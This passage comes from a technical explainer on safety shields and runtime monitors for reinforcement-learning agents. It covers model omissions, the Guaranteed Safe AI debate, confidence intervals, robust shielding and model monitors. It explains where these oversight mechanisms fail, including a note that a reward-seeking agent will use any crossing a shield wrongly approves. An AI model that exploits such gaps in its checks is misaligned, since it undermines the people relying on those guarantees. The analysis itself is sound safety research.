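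The missing category was one of several causes. The safety driver was watching a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the collision or reduced its force. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. The NTSB listed the pedestrian's impairment and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors.

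### Looking for omissions

Designers can search for missing transitions by comparing the model with recordings of the real system, a form of conformance testing. They translate each recording into the model's states and actions, then check whether the model allows every recorded step from state s to state s′ under action a. If it doesn't allow a step, either the model is missing a transition or there is an error in the recording or translation. A single recorded flight from 4A to 5B would reveal the missing gust.

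The test can show that a model is incomplete but not that it is complete. To have a 95% chance of recording a gust that occurs on 5% of flights north from 4A, the designers need 59 flights from that cell in that direction, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With 25 cells and four actions, the same coverage everywhere takes 5,900 trials, and a gust that occurs once in a thousand flights would need about 50 times as many. Recordings of an agent at work are unlikely to be so evenly spread, since the agent mostly repeats the routes that earn it the most reward. They are therefore good evidence about those routes but poor evidence about what will happen if the agent starts taking others.

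Mislabelled states and missing categories are harder to find this way. If the recording notes only the drone's position, a flight into a mislabelled 5B looks like an ordinary move unless someone also logs the crash. If the model doesn't include other drones, they are lost when the designers translate a recording into it. The designers may notice only that a drone occasionally crashes in a cell that is usually harmless. They therefore need records of accidents and near misses that aren't limited to the model's categories, and people who know the setting well enough to say what the model leaves out. Uber's safety drivers, for example, could have named the missing behaviour without a statistical test.

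### Can anyone build an adequate model for general AI?

The designer of a delivery drone can at least list the buildings, but some researchers want to extend model-based guarantees to far more general AI systems, for which nobody has a complete list of dangers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes systems with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the model or bounds the risk that it does not. The paper's definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate those effects.

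Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Systems with no explicit model and systems that use a learned simulator nobody can inspect rank lowest. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank above those. Even a perfect model of physics could leave a danger unlabelled. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that physics alone does not determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

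In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that such proofs apply only to simplified and uncertain representations of the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed but no proof that the craft would land. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world well enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather list specific threats and work on them directly.

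Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection, and one of their three replies is that a model can include uncertainty about itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets the specification in the model for n steps, then it should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is only 37%. Choosing ε is a more serious difficulty, because the designer who forgot the gust would have had no reason to choose a large value.

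Another reply is that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because an AI that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must itself be able to predict the world. But a plan needs accurate predictions only for the course of events that the planner intends, while a safety guarantee has to cover everything that might happen. People also can't inspect a model inside a neural network or use it in a proof.

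Their third reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write models down, because other people can then criticise them. But writing a model down helps less with omissions, which are often assumptions nobody realised they were making.

Nora Ammann, one of the framework's co-authors, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a useful model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without giving the exact value. For people, the hardest part of the world to model, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including a set of possible behaviours and checking the specification against each one. As with the drone, it is hard to make the set large enough to include what people really do but small enough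 that the AI is still allowed to do something useful. Ammann's example of a successful simplification is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose designers modelled the contact between the ball and the soft rubber with three extra springs. The model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But Ammann notes that the model has no certified limit on its error, so it is evidence that simple models can support good performance, not that they can support guarantees.

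In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic whom others address as Zac, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, calls the programme "vaporware" and says it suits well-understood, closed domains. Another commenter asks how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, answers that engineers can often design the problem so that they don't need such a model. To stop an AI from making dangerous DNA, for example, a synthesis machine could accept only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. This requires no model of human biology, but the guarantee depends on the list and on nobody being able to tamper with the machine.

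That answer works where a short list of permitted actions is enough, and it gives both sides some common ground. They still disagree about open-ended tasks, such as giving advice, where the effects depend on how people respond. Omohundro and Ammann also expected AI to make formal methods require much less work, and they were right about proofs. In 2026 AI systems can write long, computer-checked proofs, so the verifier is a smaller obstacle than when the framework appeared. But a verifier with a flawless proof about the drone's reduced model would still approve the flight north from 4A. AI may also help people write better models, but a person or another system still has to check those models against the world. Even for shields, which mostly deal with much narrower tasks, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists obtaining a reliable world model as an open challenge.

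## What happens when the model's probabilities are wrong?

A model can include every danger and still give one of them the wrong probability. Suppose the drone's shortest route crosses three exposed cells, and a gust in any of them would blow it into a building. The designer measures the wind on 50 occasions, records two gusts and enters a gust probability of 4%. The calculated risk of the crossing is

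1 − 0.96³ ≈ 0.115,

so a shield that accepts a total risk of 15% allows it. If the true gust rate is 8%, the real risk is 1 − 0.92³ ≈ 0.221, and the drone crashes on more than one crossing in five.

This can happen by chance even when the measurements are careful. If the true gust rate is 8%, 50 measurements will contain two gusts or fewer about 23% of the time. The shield approves the crossing only in those cases, because three gusts would put the calculated risk at 17%, above its limit.

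More routes make the problem worse. If there are ten such crossings, each with its own wind, a true gust rate of 8% and 50 measurements, the shield has about a 92% chance of approving at least one. An agent looking for a short cut will then use a crossing that the shield approved because the estimated gust rate was too low.

An error in the other direction costs reward but not safety, and absolute shields ignore probabilities altogether.

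### Small errors on long routes

How far can a slightly wrong model drift from the truth? The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, puts a limit on this, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the tightest version of it. They compare two models with the same states and actions while an agent follows the same policy in both. In each state, add up the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for the next state, and suppose the total is never more than ε. The two distributions then share at least 1 − ε/2 of their probability. Each further step preserves at least that fraction of what they still share, so after t steps they have at least

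(1 − ε/2)^t

in common. The two models can therefore disagree about the probability of a crash by at most 1 − (1 − ε/2)^t.

In the drone example, the models' probabilities differ by 4 percentage points for a gust and by another 4 for no gust, so ε is 0.08. After three steps, the models can disagree by at most 11.5 points, and the actual gap is 10.6. The older proof adds ε/2 at every step, so its limit reaches 100 points after 25 steps and keeps growing. It overstates the disagreement because it counts the same misplaced probability several times.

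Lobel and Parr use a pair of two-state models to show that their bound is tight. In one, the agent always stays in the same state. In the other, it has a small probability at each step of moving to a second state, which it never leaves. A crash also has a small probability at each step and is permanent, so shields face something close to the worst case. The table shows how the drone's error changes as the number of exposed cells grows.

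| Exposed cells | Calculated risk (4% gusts) | True risk (8% gusts) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 8.0% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 11.5% | 22.1% | 10.6 |
| 10 | 33.5% | 56.6% | 23.0 |
| 20 | 55.8% | 81.1% | 25.3 |
| 50 | 87.0% | 98.5% | 11.4 |

The gap eventually narrows because both risks approach 100%. By then, a shield with a 15% limit would block the route under either estimate. On long routes, however, much smaller gust rates matter. To keep the risk below 15% over three cells, the gust rate must be below 5.3%. Over 20 cells, it must be below 0.8%, and it takes far more data to tell 0.8% from 1.6% than to tell 5% from 10%.

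Looking fewer steps ahead doesn't solve this, because the shield then misses risk that builds up slowly. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a task in which the agent chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long. One is safe, and the other gives more reward but carries a small risk at every step. When the shield looked at most 75 steps ahead, the agent took the risky road, and its final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. When the shield looked 100 or more steps ahead, the agent took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe. In another task, near a gravity well, lengthening the horizon from 6 steps to 200 cut unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

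### From samples to intervals

In their 2026 work on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues handle estimation error by replacing each estimated probability with an interval and computing the shield for the worst values the intervals allow. They assume access to earlier data or a simulator, which they use to sample every action in every state a number of times and count where each action leads.

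They turn the counts into Clopper–Pearson intervals. Suppose an outcome occurs k times in n trials, and the designer accepts a probability τ that the interval misses the true value. The limits are

lower = Beta⁻¹(τ/2; k, n − k + 1)

upper = Beta⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, n − k),

where Beta⁻¹(q; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has a fraction q of its probability. If k is zero, the lower limit is zero, and if k equals n, the upper limit is one.

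For two gusts in 50 trials and τ = 0.05, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 13.7%, which includes the true rate of 8%. If the rate were 13.7%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of two gusts or fewer, and if it were 0.5%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of two or more.

Hoeffding's inequality gives another interval, with a margin of √(ln(2/τ) / 2n) on either side of the estimate. It is easy to compute but wide. Here the margin is 19 percentage points, so the upper limit would be 23%. Wilson intervals are often narrower than Clopper–Pearson intervals, but with limited data they can contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level, especially when that value is near 0 or 1, and crash probabilities are usually near 0. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), which applies such intervals to perception errors, uses the wider Clopper–Pearson intervals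 because Wilson intervals can fall short of their confidence level.

So far, the three exposed cells have shared one interval. The general method gives each transition its own interval, and the guarantee requires every interval to contain the true probability. If each of ψ intervals has a probability τ of missing, the chance that at least one misses is at most ψτ, so the overall confidence is at least 1 − ψτ. If the designer measures the three cells separately and wants 95% confidence in all three gust rates together, each interval can have at most a 1.67% chance of missing. Two gusts in 50 trials at each cell then give an upper limit of 16.2% for each gust rate.

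In larger models, each interval gets a much smaller share of the allowed error. One of the test environments is a grid with 225 states and five actions, which gives 253,125 possible transitions if the designer doesn't know which ones exist. With 95% overall confidence, each interval may miss with a probability of about one in five million. Even so, to show that an outcome that never occurs is rarer than a given rate, the designer needs only about 4.4 times as many samples as for a single 95% interval.

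### Planning against the worst case

The intervals define a robust MDP, which has a set of possible probability distributions for each state and action instead of a single one. Every distribution in the set must respect the intervals and add up to 1. An imaginary adversary chooses among them after the agent picks its action. Write P(s, a) for the set that belongs to action a in state s. The worst-case risk β is 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere it satisfies

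β(s) = min over a of [ max over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) β(s′) ].

This equation comes from the robust Bellman operator. The agent chooses actions to minimise the risk, and the adversary chooses probabilities to maximise it.

The adversary can't simply set every probability to its upper limit, because the total would exceed 1. Take an action that should carry the drone to a cell with a remaining risk of 2%, but may push it sideways to a cell with a risk of 10%, or into a building. Let the intervals be 80–95% for the intended cell, 3–12% for the sideways cell and 0.5–13.7% for the building. The adversary starts from the lower limits, which add up to 83.5%, and gives the remaining 16.5% to the worst outcomes first. The building goes up to its limit of 13.7%, the sideways cell gets what is left and ends at 6.3%, and the intended cell stays at 80%. The worst-case risk is

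0.137 × 1 + 0.063 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.02 ≈ 0.159.

The adversary may also choose the worst probabilities for every state at once, even if the same wind affects all the states and makes that combination impossible. This makes the shield more cautious than it needs to be. But Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that computing optimal policies is NP-hard in general when the probabilities are linked across states, whereas dynamic programming can compute them efficiently when each state's set of possible probabilities is independent of the others.

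The computed risk can also be too low because of how it is calculated. The standard procedure starts with a risk of zero in every state that isn't unsafe and applies the equation repeatedly. The values rise towards the answer, so they are too low if the computer stops early. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues had already solved this problem in their 2025 shield for known probabilities, and the robust version uses the same solution. It accepts a function β only if applying the equation once more would not raise any of its values, which makes β an upper bound on the worst-case risk.

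Finally, the shield takes over the risk budget of the 2025 shield, which starts at the permitted risk p for the whole run. The budget v(s′) that the agent declares for a next state may now not be lower than the worst-case risk β(s′). The agent may also choose at random. If ρ(a, v) is the probability of choosing action a with budgets v, and y is the current budget, the shield requires

Σ ρ(a, v) · [ max over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) v(s′) ] ≤ y.

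This is the 2025 rule for the average budget, except that the adversary now picks the probabilities.

With the single interval, whose upper limit is 13.7%, the drone's worst-case risk is 13.7% with one exposed cell left to cross, 25.5% with two and about 36% with all three. The budget is 15%, so the shield blocks the crossing. If the designer measured the cells separately, the worst-case risk would be about 41%.

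More data can change the shield's decision. If the true rate is 4% and 1,500 measurements contain 60 gusts, the upper limit falls to 5.1% and the worst-case risk to 14.6%, so the shield now permits the flight. The original estimate was also 4%, but 50 measurements were too few to rely on it.

The refusal has one exception. The rule applies to the agent's randomised choice, so a drone with a completely safe detour could still take the exposed route on up to 42% of its missions. On those missions the risk may be as high as 36%, even though the average over all missions stays within 15%.

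### What the theorem promises

The soundness theorem guarantees that if the true transition probabilities lie in the learned set and the worst-case risk at the start is at most p, then every policy that complies with the shield violates the specification in the true MDP with probability at most p. This bound applies both during and after training. The true transition probabilities lie in the learned set with probability at least 1 − ψτ, so the guarantee also holds with at least that probability.

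When the permitted risk is 15% and the confidence is 95%, the 15% limits how often runs go wrong under a given shield. The 95% means that the sampling procedure produces a misleading dataset at most 5% of the time, in which case the theorem no longer bounds the risk. If a company installs one shield in a thousand drones, they all depend on the same dataset. If that dataset is misleading, the whole fleet may be flying with more risk than its owners accepted.

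A shield that forbade everything would satisfy any safety limit, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that theirs gives up little reward when the learned model is accurate. This result needs more assumptions. Rewards must be bounded, and the worst-case risk at the start must be strictly below the limit, which leaves some slack for errors. If the shield uses a simplified state, the sequence of simplified states and actions must also determine the sequence of full states.

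The resulting bound combines the looseness of β, the error in the learned probabilities and the size of the slack. It explains why the shield approaches the best safe policy as data accumulates, but it is too loose to be of much practical use. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, which makes each step count 1% less than the one before, and a safety margin of 10 percentage points, the bound allows a loss of 28% of the range of possible returns even if the learned probabilities are off by at most 0.0001. The loss it allows rises to about 99% if they are off by 0.01. Both figures assume that β is exact and ignore one of the error terms. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the shield reduces reward much with a realistic amount of data.

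### How the robust shield performed

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two variants of each of three simulated environments. In Media Streaming, the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty without using the fast download option too much. In Color Bomb Gridworld, it must reach coloured goals while avoiding bombs. One variant lets it touch a bomb if it reaches a medic within ten steps and stays there for the next step. In Pacman, it must collect coins while evading a ghost, and in the slippery variant 10% of its moves don't go in the chosen direction.

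The experiment compared four methods. The reference was the 2025 shield with the true probabilities. The other three methods learned a model from between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. One was the same 2025 shield with point estimates, meaning the single most likely values given the data. The other two were robust shields with 95% confidence, one of which was given the list of transitions that exist, while the other had to infer it.

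With small to moderate samples, the shield based on point estimates tended to earn high rewards but often fell below the required level of safety, for example in Pacman. The robust shields stayed above that level. Both kinds of shield use essentially the same budget mechanism, so the comparison suggests that ignoring estimation error causes the failures.

When data was scarce, the robust shields earned less reward and were much safer than the specification required. In slippery Pacman, small samples left the intervals so wide that no robust shield could meet the requirement, so the researchers could not run the method. With more samples, the rewards approached those of the shield built from the true probabilities.

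Four of the six tasks required only that half of all runs be safe, while ordinary Pacman required 95% and the bomb task with medics required 99%. Each configuration was tested on only 45 episodes, 15 for each of three random seeds. Even if all 45 were safe, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval would reach down to 92%, so the episodes can reveal a shield that fails badly but can't confirm that one meets a 95% or 99% requirement. The theorem is therefore better evidence than the episodes that the robust shields succeed.

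In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a similar shield for an agent that can learn only from a fixed dataset. They use Hoeffding intervals and assume that the designer knows which transitions exist. Their theorem is weaker because it limits, with high confidence, the risk of each permitted action but not of a whole run. The risks can therefore add up, as they do in the three-state example by Heck and colleagues.

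Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four small to medium-sized benchmarks and looked at the worst 1% of results as well as the average. The shield helped most when data was scarce. In their version of Pacman, the largest benchmark, with about 118,000 states, the average of the worst 1% of shielded results was better than the average unshielded result at every dataset size. In Frozen Lake, shielded agents with little data avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal. The experiments compared the shield only with having no shield, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the intervals.

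Planning for the worst case can produce a less safe agent than planning for the best case. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares robust shields, which assume the worst value in each probability interval, with optimistic shields, which assume the best. If the chance of disaster is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one permits it. But in a task where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, robust shields led to less safe final policies. The agent found a mediocre route early and used it often, which narrowed the route's intervals and made it look safer than alternatives with less data, so the shield kept the agent on it.

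The result in the aircraft task doesn't contradict the soundness theorem, because the shield mostly found no action that met its limit and fell back on those with the lowest worst-case risk. An action's worst-case risk may be the lowest only because that action has the most data.

### What sampling cannot settle

Even if no gust appears in the samples, the intervals leave room for one. For an outcome that never occurs in n trials, the upper Clopper–Pearson limit is

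1 − (τ/2)^(1/n),

which is about 3.6% for 100 trials and τ = 0.05. A shield can live with this on a short trip. If an unseen gust could blow the drone into a building 3.6% of the time, the worst-case risk of crossing three cells is 10.5%, which is within the limit of 15%. Over 20 cells it is 52%, and on a mission with no time limit it approaches certainty.

Collecting more data lowers the limit but never brings it to zero. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin. If heads has any chance at all, someone who keeps tossing the coin will eventually get it, and no finite run of tails can show that heads is impossible.

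The designer has to assume either a list of the possible transitions, which may be incomplete, or a minimum probability p_min for every transition that exists. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use p_min when the list is unknown. They add up the lower limits on the probabilities of all the transitions they have seen. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, so there can't be another transition.

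After 100 gust-free flights north from a cell, the lower confidence limit on the probability of arriving in the intended cell is 96.4%. This rules out a gust only if the designer assumes that every possible transition has a probability above 3.6%. If the assumed minimum is 1%, ruling out a gust takes 368 gust-free flights, and if it is 0.1%, it takes 3,688.

Such a minimum is easy to justify in a simulator like the ones in these experiments, where the programmer chose the probabilities, but real wind has no guaranteed minimum. Suppose the designer assumes a minimum of 1%, but the probability of a gust on each flight is 0.1%. There is a 69% chance that 368 flights will contain no gust, in which case the designer will delete a real danger from the model.

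The way a designer collects samples can also undermine the guarantee. If a robust shield is too strict or impossible to build, the designer will naturally draw more samples and try again until it works. But an ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. Each new attempt gives the interval another chance to miss the true value, and the designer stops when the result looks favourable. Kueffner and colleagues compare this to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right", and they find the same flaw in most earlier work on estimating risks in MDPs from repeated sampling. They instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated confidence, however long the sampling continues. Their software needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method.

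Even perfect intervals describe only the process that produced the samples. If the samples come from a simulator, the intervals cover the simulator's probabilities and don't account for any difference between the simulator and the real wind. Gusts also tend to come in spells, so 50 measurements on one calm afternoon are not 50 independent trials.

The wind may also change after the measurements end. Suppose the designer measures a rate of 4% in summer and the rate rises to 10% in winter. The interval from 50 measurements, which reaches 13.7%, happens to include the winter rate. The interval from 1,500 measurements runs from 3.1% to 5.1% and excludes it. More summer data narrows the interval, which makes the shield less restrictive but also less likely to account for a change in the wind.

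## Can a running system notice that its model is wrong?

If the wind changes after the designer has measured it, the drone will meet more gusts than the model predicts or arrive in cells that the model rules out. Either is evidence that the model is wrong, but an ordinary shield doesn't use it. The shield checks each proposed action against the model without comparing the outcome with what the model predicted.

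### Checking the action and checking the result

A method called ModelPlex does both. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), its purpose is to transfer a safety proof from a model to the real machine. It turns a verified model into two small programs, each with its own proof of correctness. The controller monitor runs before an action takes effect and checks whether the model allows the action in the current state, much as a shield does. The model monitor runs afterwards and checks whether the model could have produced the observed result. This is the same check as in the conformance test described earlier, but done while the system is running.

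Suppose the drone's model contains no wind. The controller monitor allows the drone to fly north from 3A, and a gust carries it into 4B. In the model, that flight can end only in 3B, so the model monitor raises an alarm. If the model lacks only the gust at 4A, flights from other cells fit the model, and no alarm sounds until the drone flies north from 4A.

A single result can refute a model only if the model rules it out. A gust doesn't contradict a model with a 4% gust rate, and neither does a short run of gusts. If the true rate is 8%, the drone will meet four gusts in 50 flights on average, but a 4% rate would produce at least that many about 14% of the time. After 200 flights with 16 gusts, the evidence against the 4% rate is much stronger, because that rate would produce at least 16 less than 1% of the time.

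Sensor error makes the check harder. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, build monitors that accept a pair of readings if some pair of true values within the sensor's margin of error fits the model. In their example, another aircraft flies at a constant speed of 0.5, and the sensor reading may be up to 0.1 too high or too low. Two readings of the same speed can therefore differ by up to 0.2. A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings would accept successive readings of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, although no constant speed fits all three, because the first reading puts the speed between 0.4 and 0.6 and the last puts it between 0.7 and 0.9. A slow drift can therefore go undetected for a long time. Mitsch and Platzer's second monitor detects it by tracking the range of speeds that fits every reading so far.

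### Starting with several models

An alarm is more useful if the system has another model to turn to. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent several candidate models from the start, each with a proof that its controller is safe if the model is right. Their algorithm, model update learning, repeats three steps:

1. Discard every candidate that could not have produced the latest result.
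2. List the actions that all the remaining candidates consider safe.
3. Let the learning agent choose from that list.

The designers prepare the candidate models in advance, because changing a model and its proof together takes too long while the system is running. Fulton and Platzer provide a library of such changes. One adds a disturbance to the motion and widens the safety margins to match. Another replaces the original model's fixed obstacle with one that moves in a circle.

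The safety theorem has two main conditions. One of the candidate models must be accurate, and every state must have at least one action that is safe according to all the remaining candidates. The system then never enters an unsafe state. The proof is that no observation contradicts the accurate model, so the algorithm never discards it, and every action the agent takes is therefore safe according to that model.

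Adding candidate models makes it more likely that one is accurate, but it also adds restrictions, and at some point the candidates may have no safe action in common.

In an active version of the algorithm, the agent sometimes picks a safe action because its result will rule out a candidate. If such an action exists in every state for every false candidate, the probability that a false candidate remains shrinks towards zero. Without that condition, the agent may never find out which of several candidates is right, but it stays safe.

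Fulton and Platzer tested the method in two simulated driving tasks. In the first, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another car, and an unknown factor multiplies the acceleration that the controller commands. The factor could change between episodes but not during one. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no crashes, while an earlier method with a single model had 204 and collected less reward. In the second task, a car crosses a junction and then passes a pedestrian who may or may not step into a crosswalk. The algorithm restores the full set of candidates when the second part begins, since what it learned about the other car at the junction doesn't apply to the pedestrian. In both tasks, the researchers included the accurate model among the candidates.

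### Strong brakes or weak brakes

The train from the earlier example, which has to stop before a fixed point, is travelling at 20 metres per second and is 290 metres from that point. Its brakes slow it at either 1 or 0.7 metres per second squared, and the system has not determined which. Each second, the train can brake, hold its speed or accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. The table shows how far the train would travel before stopping if it took each action for one second and then braked fully.

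| Action for one second | At 20 m/s, strong brakes | At 20 m/s, weak brakes | At 19 m/s, strong brakes | At 19 m/s, weak brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 200 m | 286 m | 181 m | 258 m |
| Hold speed | 220 m | 306 m | 200 m | 277 m |
| Accelerate | 241 m | 336 m | 220 m | 305 m |

With 290 metres left, braking, holding speed and accelerating are all safe if the brakes are strong, but only braking is safe if they are weak, so the system blocks the other two. After one second of braking, the speed would be 19 metres per second with strong brakes and 19.3 with weak ones. If the measured speed is 19, the system discards the weak-brake model and, with 270.5 metres left, permits all three actions. If it had kept both models, it would still block holding speed and accelerating.

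The system would have learned nothing about the brakes by holding speed, so an active learner would test them early, while the train is still a kilometre away and every action is safe under both models.

### When the evidence is the accident

Suppose that the rails are wet and the brakes deliver only 0.5 metres per second squared, which neither candidate model allows for. After one second of braking, the train is travelling at 19.5 metres per second, and the system correctly rejects both models. But the train needs 400 metres to stop from 20 metres per second and has only 290, so it passes the stopping point at more than 10 metres per second. An earlier brake test on the same wet rails would have revealed the problem in time.

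Mitsch and Platzer's theorems give different guarantees for actions and results. If the controller monitor rejects an action, the system can replace it before it reaches the motors, and the safety proof still holds. If the model monitor rejects a result, the theorem guarantees recovery only if the fallback acts from the state before the violation began, and that state has already passed when the monitor raises the alarm. For the drone at 4A, the transition that contradicts the gust-free model is the crash into 5B. Model monitors therefore help most when a model's errors first appear in harmless places, as with the gust that carried the drone from 3A into 4B.

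In Fulton and Platzer's published algorithm, an action is available if it is safe under every remaining candidate model. If no models remain, every action passes that test, so the restrictions vanish just when the system has found that all its models are wrong. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that at least one candidate is accurate, but a real system would need a separate rule for it.

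False readings can make the monitor keep a model that is too optimistic or too cautious. Suppose the brakes are weak, but a faulty speedometer shows 19 instead of 19.3 after the first second. The system discards the correct weak-brake model, keeps the strong-brake model and lets the train accelerate. Even if the train brakes fully from the next second on, it stops about 44 metres too late. Later readings may show that the strong-brake model is wrong, but the algorithm never restores a discarded model. If the brakes are strong but the speedometer shows 19.3, the system wrongly keeps the weak-brake model, which only makes the train slower than necessary.

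A monitor can allow for a known measurement error, but it then takes longer to detect that the model is wrong. If the speedometer may be off by 0.2 metres per second either way, the monitor can need up to three seconds of braking to tell the two kinds of brakes apart. Mitsch and Platzer's guarantees assume that sensor errors never exceed their stated bounds.

### Learning the whole model

When nobody can write down even a few candidate models, the system can learn one from its own experience. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, do this for simulated robots with cameras. A neural network called a world model compresses each image into a short code and predicts how the code will change after each action. As the robot collects data, training brings these predictions closer to what the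 camera then records. Another part of the network learns to predict violations of the safety rule.

At each step, the shield uses the world model to simulate many possible futures, with the agent's own policy choosing the actions, and calculates the fraction that stay safe for a set number of steps. If the tolerated risk is Δ and the sampling error is at most ε, the agent keeps control only if this fraction is at least 1 − Δ + ε. Otherwise, a backup policy trained to avoid violations chooses the action. The probabilistic shields described earlier assume that the agent will act as safely as possible after its next action, while this shield estimates what the agent would do under its own policy.

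By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 simulated futures are enough to estimate the risk to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 are enough to estimate it to within one. But this is the risk in the world model, so if the model has not learned to recognise a hazard, more simulations make the estimate more precise without correcting it. The guarantee therefore depends on how close the world model is to reality. When the backup policy takes over, safety also depends on that policy having finished learning. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that their method can't give guarantees as strong as those of classical shields.

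They report far fewer violations than with other safety-oriented learning algorithms. Without further changes, however, rewards varied widely between runs. They suspect this happened because the agent kept steering towards a hazard on its preferred route while the shield kept braking. Penalising the agent for violations during training made the results more stable.

### Measuring unknown quantities

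Often the designer knows the equations of motion but not every number in them. The train shield by Feng and colleagues, which assumes the weakest braking within its current bounds, tightens those bounds by averaging noisy measurements and adding a safety margin. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the margin for n equally weighted measurements is

z · σ / √n,

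where z depends on how small the chance of a wrong bound must be. For a chance of one in a million, z is about 4.75.

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the measured braking averages 1 metre per second squared. After one measurement, the shield can rely on braking of only about 0.52 metres per second squared, so it must allow 381 metres for a train at 20 metres per second to stop. After 25 measurements, it can rely on 0.90 and needs to allow only 221 metres.

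Each new bound uses part of a fixed safety budget. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe run is at most the initial budget. To prevent cherry-picking, the agent must decide which measurements to combine before it sees their values, and it can't reuse a measurement at a later step. The theorem also assumes that the equations and the error distribution are correct. The bounds on the brakes can only tighten, so if the brakes wear out during a run, the shield won't become more restrictive again.

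In all their simulated case studies, the shielded agents never crashed, with or without updates to the bounds, but the updates improved performance. A shielded train that carried goods over a hill earned a return of 7.0 with updates and 5.5 without. An unshielded train earned 8.3 but crashed about 111 times during training. In another task, a robot with a lamp had to find a bridge across a river at night. With updates, it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge, but without them it never learned to cross.

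Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, require less knowledge of the equations. Their robots face unknown friction, mass, gravity, damping and inertia, which can change from one episode to the next. Before training, neural networks learn a set of basic motion patterns g₁ to gₖ from 1,000 recorded episodes. During operation, the system predicts the next state as a weighted sum,

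b₁g₁(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a),

and repeatedly adjusts the weights b to fit the latest observed transitions. This takes little computation because the networks themselves stay fixed.

The shield then adds a margin based on its recent prediction errors. In the basic version, the margin equals the second-largest error when there are 99 past errors and the target failure rate is 2%. An action passes if the robot would stay clear of the hazard even with the margin. If none of the sampled actions passes, the shield takes the one with the best score.

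Kwon and colleagues prove a limit on the share of time steps with a violation:

δ + ε̄(1 − δ).

Here δ is the failure rate of the predictions, and ε̄ reflects how often the shield fails to find a safe action. The limit on the share of unsafe steps ranges from δ, if the shield always finds a safe action, to 100%, if it never does. Even in the best case, the paper's δ of 2% allows 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. The theorem also assumes that the margin keeps covering the errors at the intended rate. After a sudden change, the margin widens only once the predictions have started to fail.

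The tests used parameter values outside the training range and extra obstacles. In every task, the shield gave one of the best balances between reward and violations when combined with a training method that discourages risky actions. The shield had to check actions on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task, and the full method increased computing time by 5% to 45%. The results come from three training runs per method.

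### Counting outcomes during training

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues learn their probability intervals before the agent starts. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead uses data from the agent's own training. The designer lists the possible transitions, and the system counts how often each one occurs. Every 1,000 episodes, it updates the probabilities and recomputes the shield.

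The default update rule starts with a wide interval from L to U for each transition. If the transition occurs k times in n trials, the new limits are

(10L + k) / (10 + n) and (10U + k) / (10 + n).

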